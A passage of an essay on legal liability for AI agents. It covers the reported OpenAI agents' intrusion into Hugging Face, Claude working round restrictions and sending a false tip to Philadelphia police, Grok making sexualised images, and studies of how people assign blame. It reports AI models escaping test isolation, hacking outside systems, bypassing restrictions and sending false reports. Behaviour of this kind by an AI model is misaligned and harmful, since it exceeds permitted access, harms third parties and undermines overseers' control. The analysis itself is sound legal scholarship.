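If a person had done what the models did, it would probably have been a crime. But *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points to a gap in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The law does not treat a model as a person, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to get into Hugging Face.

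OpenAI's staff did intend the models to break into the test exercises. English law can transfer a criminal intention from one victim to another, so someone who tries to kill one man and kills his neighbour instead is still a murderer. That rule would not help a prosecutor here, because attacking your own test exercise is not a crime, so there is no criminal intention to transfer.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that AI agents are challenging the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. In *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Mills (2026) reports that nobody had filed criminal charges over the Hugging Face intrusion by mid-October, and that Senators Josh Hawley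 and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators".

A legislature could fill the gap by punishing *recklessness*, which means knowing about a serious risk and unreasonably taking it. Both statutes already do this in part. In the United States, someone who deliberately breaks into a computer commits a further offence by recklessly damaging it, and in Britain it is an offence to recklessly impair a computer through an act the person knows is unauthorised. But those rules apply recklessness only to the damage, and still require someone to have knowingly broken in or interfered. The legislature would have to extend recklessness to the access itself.

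Even then, a prosecutor would need to know what particular people at OpenAI had understood. An employee who saw that agents were escaping and carried on with the tests may have been reckless, while one who never noticed the warnings was at most negligent. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, suggests that OpenAI was reckless because it had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. The paper is good evidence that the company knew of the general risk, but weaker evidence that the staff running this test expected the isolation to fail.

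Negligence would be easier to prove, but it could make a criminal of a student whose homemade agent enters someone's server by accident. Criminal law mostly punishes carelessness only when it causes the gravest harm, such as death. An offence aimed at individuals might also lead to the conviction of whichever engineer configured the test, much as the safety driver was the only person convicted of a crime after the Tempe crash.

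An offence aimed at companies would avoid that problem. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under a similar law for agents, the company would have to prove that its precautions were adequate, and prosecutors would not have to find an employee with a guilty mind. The bribery offence depends on a person having committed bribery, so a law for agents would have to cover acts that would be crimes if a person had done them knowingly.

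### A false tip to the police

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported less serious incidents on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

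In one case, which Fortune also covered, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. Knowingly giving the police false information about a crime is usually an offence, but here again nobody at the company knew. If a detective had spent a week following the tip, the city would have lost the money spent on that work and had no one to prosecute. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, which they called "unacceptable". Anthropic could have prevented that delay by checking its logs sooner, even if it could not have predicted what the model would do.

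Regulators can also act without proving that anyone intended a break-in. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In October the European Commission disclosed that its AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

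The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or in January if the decision slips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

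Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption fits OpenAI's prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released. The exemption is also odd because it may apply when a company is testing a model with the safeguards removed.

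### California bars the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, deals with one part of the problem in civil law. It applies when a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant cannot argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

When the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined the bill in June 2025, it found no defendant who had won with this defence. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. The committee wanted to rule the defence out in advance because it took the tool view that humans are responsible for the harms they cause, however autonomous "the tools they use" may be. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, added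 the practical reason that AI has no insurance or bank account.

TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even when it bore on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, or on the fault of others. They did not argue for the autonomy defence itself. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still answer them. The final law nevertheless explicitly permits those three kinds of evidence. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute's letter, Senate amendments removed the opposition.

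| What a company might argue | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent did it by itself | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen that it would | Permitted |
| The damage would have happened anyway | Permitted |
| A supplier's faulty software was partly to blame | Permitted |

The first two arguments in the table sound alike, and a good lawyer may be able to turn one into the other. But the first, if it worked, would let a company escape liability however careless it had been. To make the second, a company has to present evidence about its tests and earlier incidents, which the plaintiff can then challenge. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain the warning signs.

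AB 316 does not make anyone liable without proof of fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute compares an AI company to "a negligent owner of a dangerous dog", who cannot shift the blame to the dog. California law is stricter than that on dog owners, who generally have to pay for a bite even if they were careful.

In the first prominent test of the law, a legal nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It wants an order restricting how OpenAI develops its agents. Hugging Face would receive no money even if LASST wins.

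LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which also allows some civil claims, and uses AB 316 to preempt the defence that the agents did the hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. AB 316 only removes a defence and doesn't establish knowledge, so LASST also has to show that people at OpenAI knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no court has ruled on it.

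### Two European directives

The EU has made it easier to sue the makers of defective software, but has dropped a proposed companion law on carelessness. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Because it counts software, including AI, as a product, an injured person only has to prove a defect, some damage and a causal link between them.

Several of the directive's rules suit agents well. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. That is almost the reverse of Matthias's argument that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker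 refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose a family buys an agent to organise its computer files, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. Under the directive, the family could claim compensation for the lost data, and the maker could not defend itself just by saying that it hadn't expected the agent to do this. The maker could still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

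Hugging Face could not have used the directive, even if it had applied in July. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it does not cover data that people use for professional purposes. Makers are also not liable for products they never put on the market, such as OpenAI's prototype.

The companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to a company in that position. It covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Proving that a company was careless is often easier than proving that its carelessness made an opaque system behave in a particular way, so the proposal would have let courts presume that link in some cases once the claimant had proved fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hacked company in Europe now has to rely on each country's ordinary negligence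 law and prove the link itself.

### Four views of the same break-in

The tool view usually fails to identify which people are responsible, but it works well for the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI had built the models, set the goal and turned the safeguards off. The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act held whoever uses a tool responsible for its results, and only OpenAI was using these models. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, who likewise says that "AI did it" is not an excuse in law. But the tool view is less useful to a prosecutor. If the models were tools, the basic hacking offence applies only if somebody used them to break into Hugging Face on purpose, and apparently nobody did.

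Critics of the label predict that blame will fall on the nearest person. That did not happen publicly in this case, perhaps because there was no driver or clerk for reporters to find. The case is closer to Nissenbaum's example of a bank clerk who blames the computer, except that the blame fell on "rogue" models. It is less clearly agency laundering, which requires a company to obscure its own part. OpenAI disclosed on the first day that it had turned the safeguards off, and later admitted that it had missed warnings. Its critics have a stronger complaint about the records it had not given Hugging Face.

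The idea of a responsibility gap explains little here. OpenAI may have been unable to predict that its models would choose Hugging Face, but it had reason to expect that they might escape and attack something. The next company will find it even harder to claim surprise, as Mishcon de Reya points out. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it, which is roughly what Floridi and Sanders recommend, but this covered none of Hugging Face's costs. Making the agents legal persons would not have helped either, because any money they held would have had to come from OpenAI.

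Ayres and Balkin would ignore the label and ask whether a reasonable company would have run this test after earlier escapes and with the safeguards off. On the published facts, OpenAI would have difficulty showing that its conduct was reasonable. A negligence claim could still fail in the United States, where courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. Enterprise liability would make OpenAI pay without proof of carelessness, but only if a legislature or court extended it to such losses.

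Either rule would address only one of Delangue's two demands, the one for compensation. To get the agents' records without OpenAI's consent, Hugging Face would probably have to sue and ask the court to order their disclosure. A regulator could also demand the records, but might not share them with Hugging Face.

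## What companies call their systems, and to whom

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused", but when Adam Raine's parents sued, it described ChatGPT as a service that their son had misused. Companies have different reasons for their choice of words when they describe the same technology to customers, courts, regulators and reporters, and IBM was already varying its descriptions by audience in the 1950s.

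### IBM and the "electronic brain"

In January 1948 IBM announced a giant calculator called the SSEC. Its head, Thomas Watson Sr., had the machine set up in the lobby of the Madison Avenue headquarters, where people on the pavement could watch thousands of lights flashing. Infostory's *Creating the Public Image of Computers* quotes a text from IBM's archives that calls the SSEC one of the world's best-known "electronic brains".

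That image attracted attention, but it also frightened the office workers who would have to work with the machines. *Collier's* magazine asked, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" In 1955 Time's *The Brain Builders* still referred to IBM's "brains". Thomas Watson Jr., by then the company's president, talked instead about automating "slow and laborious human drudgery" so that people could do creative work. But he also spoke of putting "electric energy in the place of brain power", which might have worried a payroll clerk.

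In *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (2010), the historian Nathan Ensmenger describes a long campaign to reassure the public. He writes that IBM partly sponsored *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy about librarians who fear that a computer will take their jobs. The computer breaks down when a technician asks about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and a hairpin fixes it. According to the Computer History Museum, after IBM machines tallied votes in the 1960 election, the company ran advertisements with the question "Who won the computer battle last night?" and the answer "You did".

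IBM was responding to fears about jobs, not to a dispute over who should pay for mistakes. Some evidence supported its position on jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies, in which only nine of 2,800 employees affected by a large new computer lost their jobs. Charles Yood, who researched the subject in IBM's archives, adds that some companies avoided layoffs by moving people to other departments and waiting for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

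If a computer only does what people tell it to, a lender that wrongly repossesses a car cannot blame the computer. IBM's customers may not have welcomed this side effect of the message.

### Did IBM play down its own AI research?

In a popular story that goes further, IBM gave up AI to calm its customers. In Rozek's version (*Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, 2014), news of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, scared customers so badly that orders for the IBM 701 stopped. In this telling, IBM then announced that it would suspend AI research and sent its sales staff to say that computers "can only do what we program them to do".

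Rozek gives no sources, and the detail about orders looks wrong. A year before the conference, *Time* had reported that IBM had delivered 19 Model 701s and was taking orders for a newer model. The newer model gave customers a simpler reason to stop ordering the 701.

A better source is Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, which NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI* quotes at length. McCorduck writes that stockholders challenged Thomas Watson over the money IBM was spending on game-playing programs. Sales executives also worried that customers would find such programs threatening and refuse to buy the machines, so they made a "deliberate decision" to present the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". Ada Lovelace's remark that the machine does only what people order it to do became a slogan.

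Other evidence supports parts of this. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) confirms that IBM's interest in AI cooled, and that an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. But work on checkers and chess continued, and the council's account does not mention customers' fears. IBM had not always hidden this work. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the company showed its checkers program on television in February 1956, and Watson correctly predicted that exhibiting it to shareholders would raise the share price by 15 points. This does not refute McCorduck, because it happened before IBM's alleged change in attitude.

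The reassuring sales campaign and the loss of enthusiasm for AI are both well documented. The claim that one caused the other rests mainly on McCorduck, and she also offers a second explanation, that stockholders thought the games were a waste of money.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, seems to have believed the slogan for reasons of his own. He argued in 1960 that a machine "is not a genie", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). By 1964 his program was beating him consistently, but he told *Fortune* that a machine still could not do anything until someone had shown it how to proceed (Burck 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). Samuel worked for IBM, but he was not presenting the computer as a quick moron, since he also expected businessmen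 to be discussing their problems with computers within about twenty years. Deborah Johnson later made a similar argument that programs that learn do so in the way somebody programmed them to.

### The slide from 1979

IBM's most quoted statement on responsibility is a page in large capital letters, supposedly from 1979. It says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

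*A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what is known about a page attributed to IBM. The earliest copy Willison found online is a photograph that Twitter user @bumblebike posted in February 2017, who said the page came from internal IBM training. Willison's correspondent Jonty Wareing says someone found the page while going through their father's work documents. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched several times without finding the page.

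The page may still be genuine, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. But nobody can now examine the original, and its date and origin rest on the word of the person who posted the photograph. Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) says its author is sure of having heard the principle as a computer science student, which suggests that the idea was circulating but not that IBM taught it.

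People who quote the page tend to be more certain of its origin. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) presents it as a slide from an IBM presentation. An article on IBM's own website opens with the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" (Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*), although the company's archivist could not find any such document. Even if the page is genuine, it shows what somebody taught in one training course, not necessarily IBM's policy.

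The page tells managers not to hand the decision to a computer at all, so it also does not quite express the tool view. Someone who holds that view can let a computer approve loans, as long as people answer for the results. The law firm Baker Botts points out that California's AB 316 starts from the opposite assumption, that AI systems do make decisions, so the people and organisations behind them must answer for those decisions.

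### Grok and the pen

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI made it easy to edit photographs with its chatbot Grok, which is built into his social network X. Users told Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in pictures of real people, and it posted the results publicly in reply. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) cites an estimate that such requests reached 6,700 an hour.

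The first apology for Grok's sexualized images of children came from Grok itself, after a user asked it to write one. The message began "I deeply regret an incident", while xAI stayed silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). Some reporters treated the message as a statement. User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* objected that this made it look as if someone had taken responsibility when nobody had. Grok could not switch off the feature or compensate anyone. xAI had not posted the message, so this was more the reporters' mistake than the company's, but it spared xAI some embarrassment.

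An X user called DogeDesigner then offered the opposite description, arguing that saying Grok made inappropriate images was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", because the person holding the pen decides what it writes. Musk replied to the post on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (Soap Central, *We’re not kidding*). X's safety account repeated the warning and said that X would remove illegal material, suspend accounts permanently and work with the police (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026).

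In his reply, Musk wrote about punishing users and did not say that xAI had no responsibility. But his comparison with uploading leaves out xAI's part. A person who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas these users typically supplied an ordinary photograph and a sentence, and xAI's computers made the picture.

In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) lists choices that xAI made before anyone typed a request. In its standing instructions, xAI told Grok that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Its software could recognise explicit images, but X put a warning over them instead of blocking them. Unlike most image generators, Grok published its images straight to a social network. Salvaggio also speculates that the instruction about teenagers may have drawn the model's attention to what it was meant to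 handle. That would be hard to establish without testing the model, but the other examples do not depend on it.

Regulators did not accept that the users' guilt settled the matter. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, and French officials referred the images to prosecutors (Lacsina, 2026, *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general each opened a formal investigation.

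X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026). Some users reported that they could still get round them. On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok refused illegal requests and that if "adversarial hacking" ever got past it, the company would fix the bug. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. A sexualised image need not show anyone naked, so the estimate does not strictly contradict Musk's denial, which was narrower than his critics' allegation.

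His defence also contradicts DogeDesigner's, because a pen does not refuse requests, and two weeks after selling it, the manufacturer cannot change what it will write.

American law gave xAI less reason to act. DiResta and Szóka explain that the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images after someone reports them, but does not require AI companies to stop their systems from making new ones.

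### Copilots, agents and the small print

Product names often suggest a colleague. Microsoft sells Copilot, Salesforce advertises "digital labor", and in 2024 a start-up called Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". IBM has been more cautious. *Learning to trust AI systems* says the company prefers "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because it aims to improve human expertise rather than replicate it.

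The companies' contracts, by contrast, put responsibility on the user. Under the OpenAI terms of use that took effect in December 2024, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before relying on it or sharing it. Microsoft's October 2025 terms for individual users stated that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that people used it at their own risk. Anthropic's consumer terms of the same month covered what Claude does as well as what it writes. Anthropic made users responsible for "all Actions" and told them not to rely on an action without confirming its accuracy.

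Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a hotel for June, and it books a non-refundable $900 room for July. Under terms like Anthropic's, she, rather than the maker, is responsible for the mistake. She may have been able to check the booking only after the agent had made it. A human travel agent who made the same mistake would normally owe her the money, because human agents owe their clients reasonable care. So the word "agent" may lead her to expect a protection that the contract takes away. "Copilot" is less misleading in this respect, because a real co-pilot is under a captain's command.

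Makers accept more responsibility when their customers have more bargaining power. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, as long as they use its built-in filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar promises. These companies can evidently take responsibility for what their systems produce when they have a commercial reason to.

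The terms also bind only the people who accept them, so if the agent damages a stranger's computer, the stranger can still sue the maker. The maker may then try to recover the money from the user.

### Makers who ask for judgement

Some makers have published documents that fit poorly with "just a tool". In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic calls Claude a new kind of entity, says it is uncertain whether Claude has moral status, and hopes that Claude will own up to its mistakes. It often compares Claude to an employee but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

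The document even grades Claude's responsibility the way people grade each other's. It says Claude should hold itself to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it does on instruction. It also says harm Claude causes directly is usually worse than harm someone else freely chooses to commit with its help, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to a burglar.

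Anthropic describes Claude as an agent but still treats humans as responsible for it. Its constitution calls the company "ultimately responsible for Claude" and says that businesses building on the model take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their own platforms. But the woman with the hotel booking would find it odd to be responsible for all of Claude's actions when Anthropic is ultimately responsible for Claude.

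OpenAI stays nearer to the tool view. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The spec is based on faithfulness to human intent, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. Instructions are usually the best guide to what people want, but OpenAI also wants its models to use judgement where instructions run out, which people don't expect of an ordinary tool. A company that trains a system to use judgement weakens its own argument that the system only did what the user told it to do.

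### The companies' defence

Companies can reply that these documents serve different purposes. An advertisement describes what a product is for, a contract divides risk between two parties, and a court filing responds to legal claims. When Anthropic calls itself ultimately responsible for Claude, it is explaining why its instructions outrank a customer's, not offering to cover a loss such as the price of a hotel room. A company can accept responsibility for a system's design and limit its liability for a particular loss without contradicting itself.

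They can also say that a user who breaks the law should answer for it. On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting a minor. Deepfake Watch reports xAI's allegations that he opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his requests after Grok refused them. If that is true, he deserves most of the blame for those images, and the software's bad design does not excuse him.

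His guilt would not clear xAI, though, because two parties can be at fault for the same harm. A week earlier, girls suing X and xAI had expanded their proposed class action, accusing the companies of building "nudify" tools and obstructing police investigations, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026). xAI's suit against the user may help the girls' case. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* points out that by suing, xAI acknowledged that people could still use Grok to make such images.

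The "just a tool" defence is weakest when a company gives two audiences different answers to the same question. Tesla told drivers how attentive they had to be through both the name "Autopilot" and the manual. Workday advertised software that sorted candidates automatically, and later told a judge that it had made none of the disputed decisions. The applicants' lawyers can compare Workday's two statements because both are about who rejects applicants.

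## Does the wording change whom people blame?

Companies that call a system a "tool", an "agent" or a "copilot" presumably expect the word to influence customers, regulators and jurors. Researchers have tested part of that expectation by asking participants to read *vignettes*, short invented stories about a machine that did something harmful or impressive, and judge who was responsible. How a story describes the machine seems to affect their answers, though usually not by much, and calling the machine an agent does not necessarily protect its maker.

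### What people mean when they blame a computer

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, wanted to know whether people who blame a computer really mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university about two stories. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, an error led a system to reject a qualified job applicant.

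On average, 21 percent of the students, or about six of them, consistently blamed the computer. It made no significant difference whether the system ran by itself, with a low-ranking operator such as a hospital orderly, or under an expert such as the patient's physician. With so few students, though, a real difference could easily have gone undetected in the interviews.

When the students blamed the computer, 96 percent of their reasons were that it had taken part in the events leading to the harm. When they blamed people, 80 percent of their reasons were that somebody had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. So they mostly meant that the computer had caused the harm and that the people deserved blame for it. These are different senses of "responsible", so a student could believe both.

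Seventy-nine percent of the students also said that computers make decisions. Whichever answer they gave, nearly all the students reasoned that computers follow rules or lack free will. Although they agreed about how the machine worked, they disagreed about whether to call the result a decision.

### Tool or agent: an experiment with a picture

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an algorithm, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind", but Obvious, the Paris collective that received all the money, had selected, printed and marketed it. Obvious apparently used a lightly adapted version of code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer, had put online.

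*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies built around a similar story. The second is the most direct test of the tool label. Its 320 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, all read about an artist named Alice, as well as a technologist who had created the software, a curator who chose the final picture, and a crowd of people whose photographs went into it.

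In the tool version, the software was called ImageBrush and carried out simple commands while Alice planned the picture. In the agent version, it was called SARA and described as a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from Alice. The picture either sold for $400,000 or broke copyright law and led to a $400,000 fine. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 7 and divided the money or the fine among the four human parties.

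The paper gives test statistics but no standardised effect sizes. If the two groups were about equal in size, the statistics imply the differences below, given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied.

| Party | Effect of the agent version on responsibility | Effect on share of the award or fine |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | +0.29 | Not eligible |
| Artist (the user) | −0.38 | −0.60 |
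| Technologist (the maker) | +0.35 | +0.49 |
| Curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd | No clear change | No clear change |

A difference of 0.3 is small. Suppose the answers in each group followed a bell curve. Someone who had read the agent version would then give the AI a higher rating than someone who had read the tool version about 58 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest effect, on the artist's money, corresponds to about 66 percent. (The probability the paper prints for the AI result, 0.0004, looks like a misprint, since its own test statistic implies about 0.005. The result is still statistically significant.)

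Joanna Bryson and Deborah Johnson feared that calling a machine an agent would let people escape responsibility. Here, participants who read about an agent did assign less responsibility to the user, but they assigned more to the maker. The results better fit the complaint of the tool label's critics, because the word "tool" shifted responsibility from the maker to the user. The pattern was similar for the fine and the award. If jurors react as these participants did, a software company that expects to be sued would have some reason to prefer "tool".

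However, the two versions differ in what happens as well as in wording. Alice plans the picture and combines the photographs in one version, and SARA does both in the other. A reader could therefore hold Alice less responsible because she did less, not because of the wording. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the software's behaviour from that of the human-like language.

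A cleaner test would keep the events the same and change only the description. Even a small change in wording might matter. Freire and colleagues point out that a sentence beginning "ChatGPT says" already presents the program as a speaker.

### People can call it a tool and still hold it responsible

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Longin, Bahrami and Deroy asked 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as another car with priority approached. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could give warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In some versions of the scenario, the assistant was switched off. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100.

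When the story ended in a crash, participants gave the assistant 47 points more blame if it was on than if it was off, and the driver 28 points less. When there was no crash, the assistant got 137 points more credit if it was on and the driver got 43 less, so people gave the AI much more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

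Yet the participants consistently described the assistant as a tool without accepting the tool view, in which only people are responsible. So even if a company persuades jurors to call its system a tool, they may still blame the system.

In a smaller follow-up with 194 people, the warning system had no AI, and its rating did not rise when it was on. Longin and colleagues concluded that people share responsibility with a machine only if it has AI. The machine's ratings support this well, but the driver's ratings support it less, because they still fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was on. This drop was not statistically significant in their model, but much of the 28-point drop in the main study may have had nothing to do with AI.

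### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies of invented crashes. In the main stories, a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Other stories, used for comparison, had two human drivers, two machine drivers or only one driver. When a human and a machine shared control and only one of them made an error, participants mostly blamed whichever one had made it. But if one kept the car heading towards the pedestrian and the other failed to intervene, participants blamed the human more.

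In the first study, with 786 participants, the gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. The machine also received 11 to 15 points less blame when it shared control with a human than with a second machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. This is probably the closest experimental support for M. C. Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a human operator absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology.

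In later studies, the gap shrank to about 11 points among 375 people who read the stories as realistic newspaper articles, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine warn that juries might be too lenient towards car makers and suggest that safety standards should come from federal law instead. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence that juries would be too lenient, though there may be other good reasons for federal standards.

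Rating blame in a study also differs from reaching a verdict. The *Benavides* jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla, which fits the pattern, but those jurors had heard evidence about a particular driver and design. Study participants read a few sentences that present the facts as certain, they answer alone, and their answers cost nobody any money. In a trial, the two sides usually dispute the facts, the judge explains the law, and the jurors have to persuade each other.

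### Who chose the harmful step?

Disputes over AI agents often depend on whether the user asked for the harmful act or only for the result. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied this in five studies of British and American participants. In their basic story, an AI hacks into bank accounts to make money for its user.

In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions and rated blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The ratings were almost the same when the AI had also chosen the goal.

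Participants blamed people more than machines for the same decision, though. In another study, which reversed the roles, an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. The person received 94 points, compared with the 74 that the AI had received when it made that decision. Even when the AI specifically ordered the hacking, participants blamed the person who carried it out more than the AI.

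The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the losses. They also rated the user lower than before, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The user's ratings fell most in the version where the user had only asked for money, even though the new story added that the user had left the AI unsupervised. People can therefore blame an AI and still blame its maker. These participants readily found a human to hold responsible, but Matthias's responsibility gap is about whether such blame is fair, which a survey cannot settle.

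The last study comes closest to changing only the description. The AI still chose to hack the banks, but the story now described it as a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier study. The two studies had different participants, and the later group was older on average, so the comparison is imperfect. If the effect is real, explaining a system's components to a jury could help its user more than arguing over whether the system is a tool.

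### Vague orders and cheating

People may also use an AI's freedom to choose the means to avoid facing what they are asking for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die ten times and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine:

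- About 75 percent stayed honest if they had to write an explicit rule for each number.
- About half did if they instead chose example data to train the machine.
- Only about 15 percent did if they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second experiment gave similar results. The dial may somewhat overstate how dishonest people were, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. Still, the contrast with explicit rules is large. Köbis and colleagues think a vague goal makes cheating feel less wrong because people never have to say exactly what they want the machine to do.

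When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not request significantly more cheating from an AI than from a human assistant. But about half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying. The AI models, which are now old, overwhelmingly obeyed.

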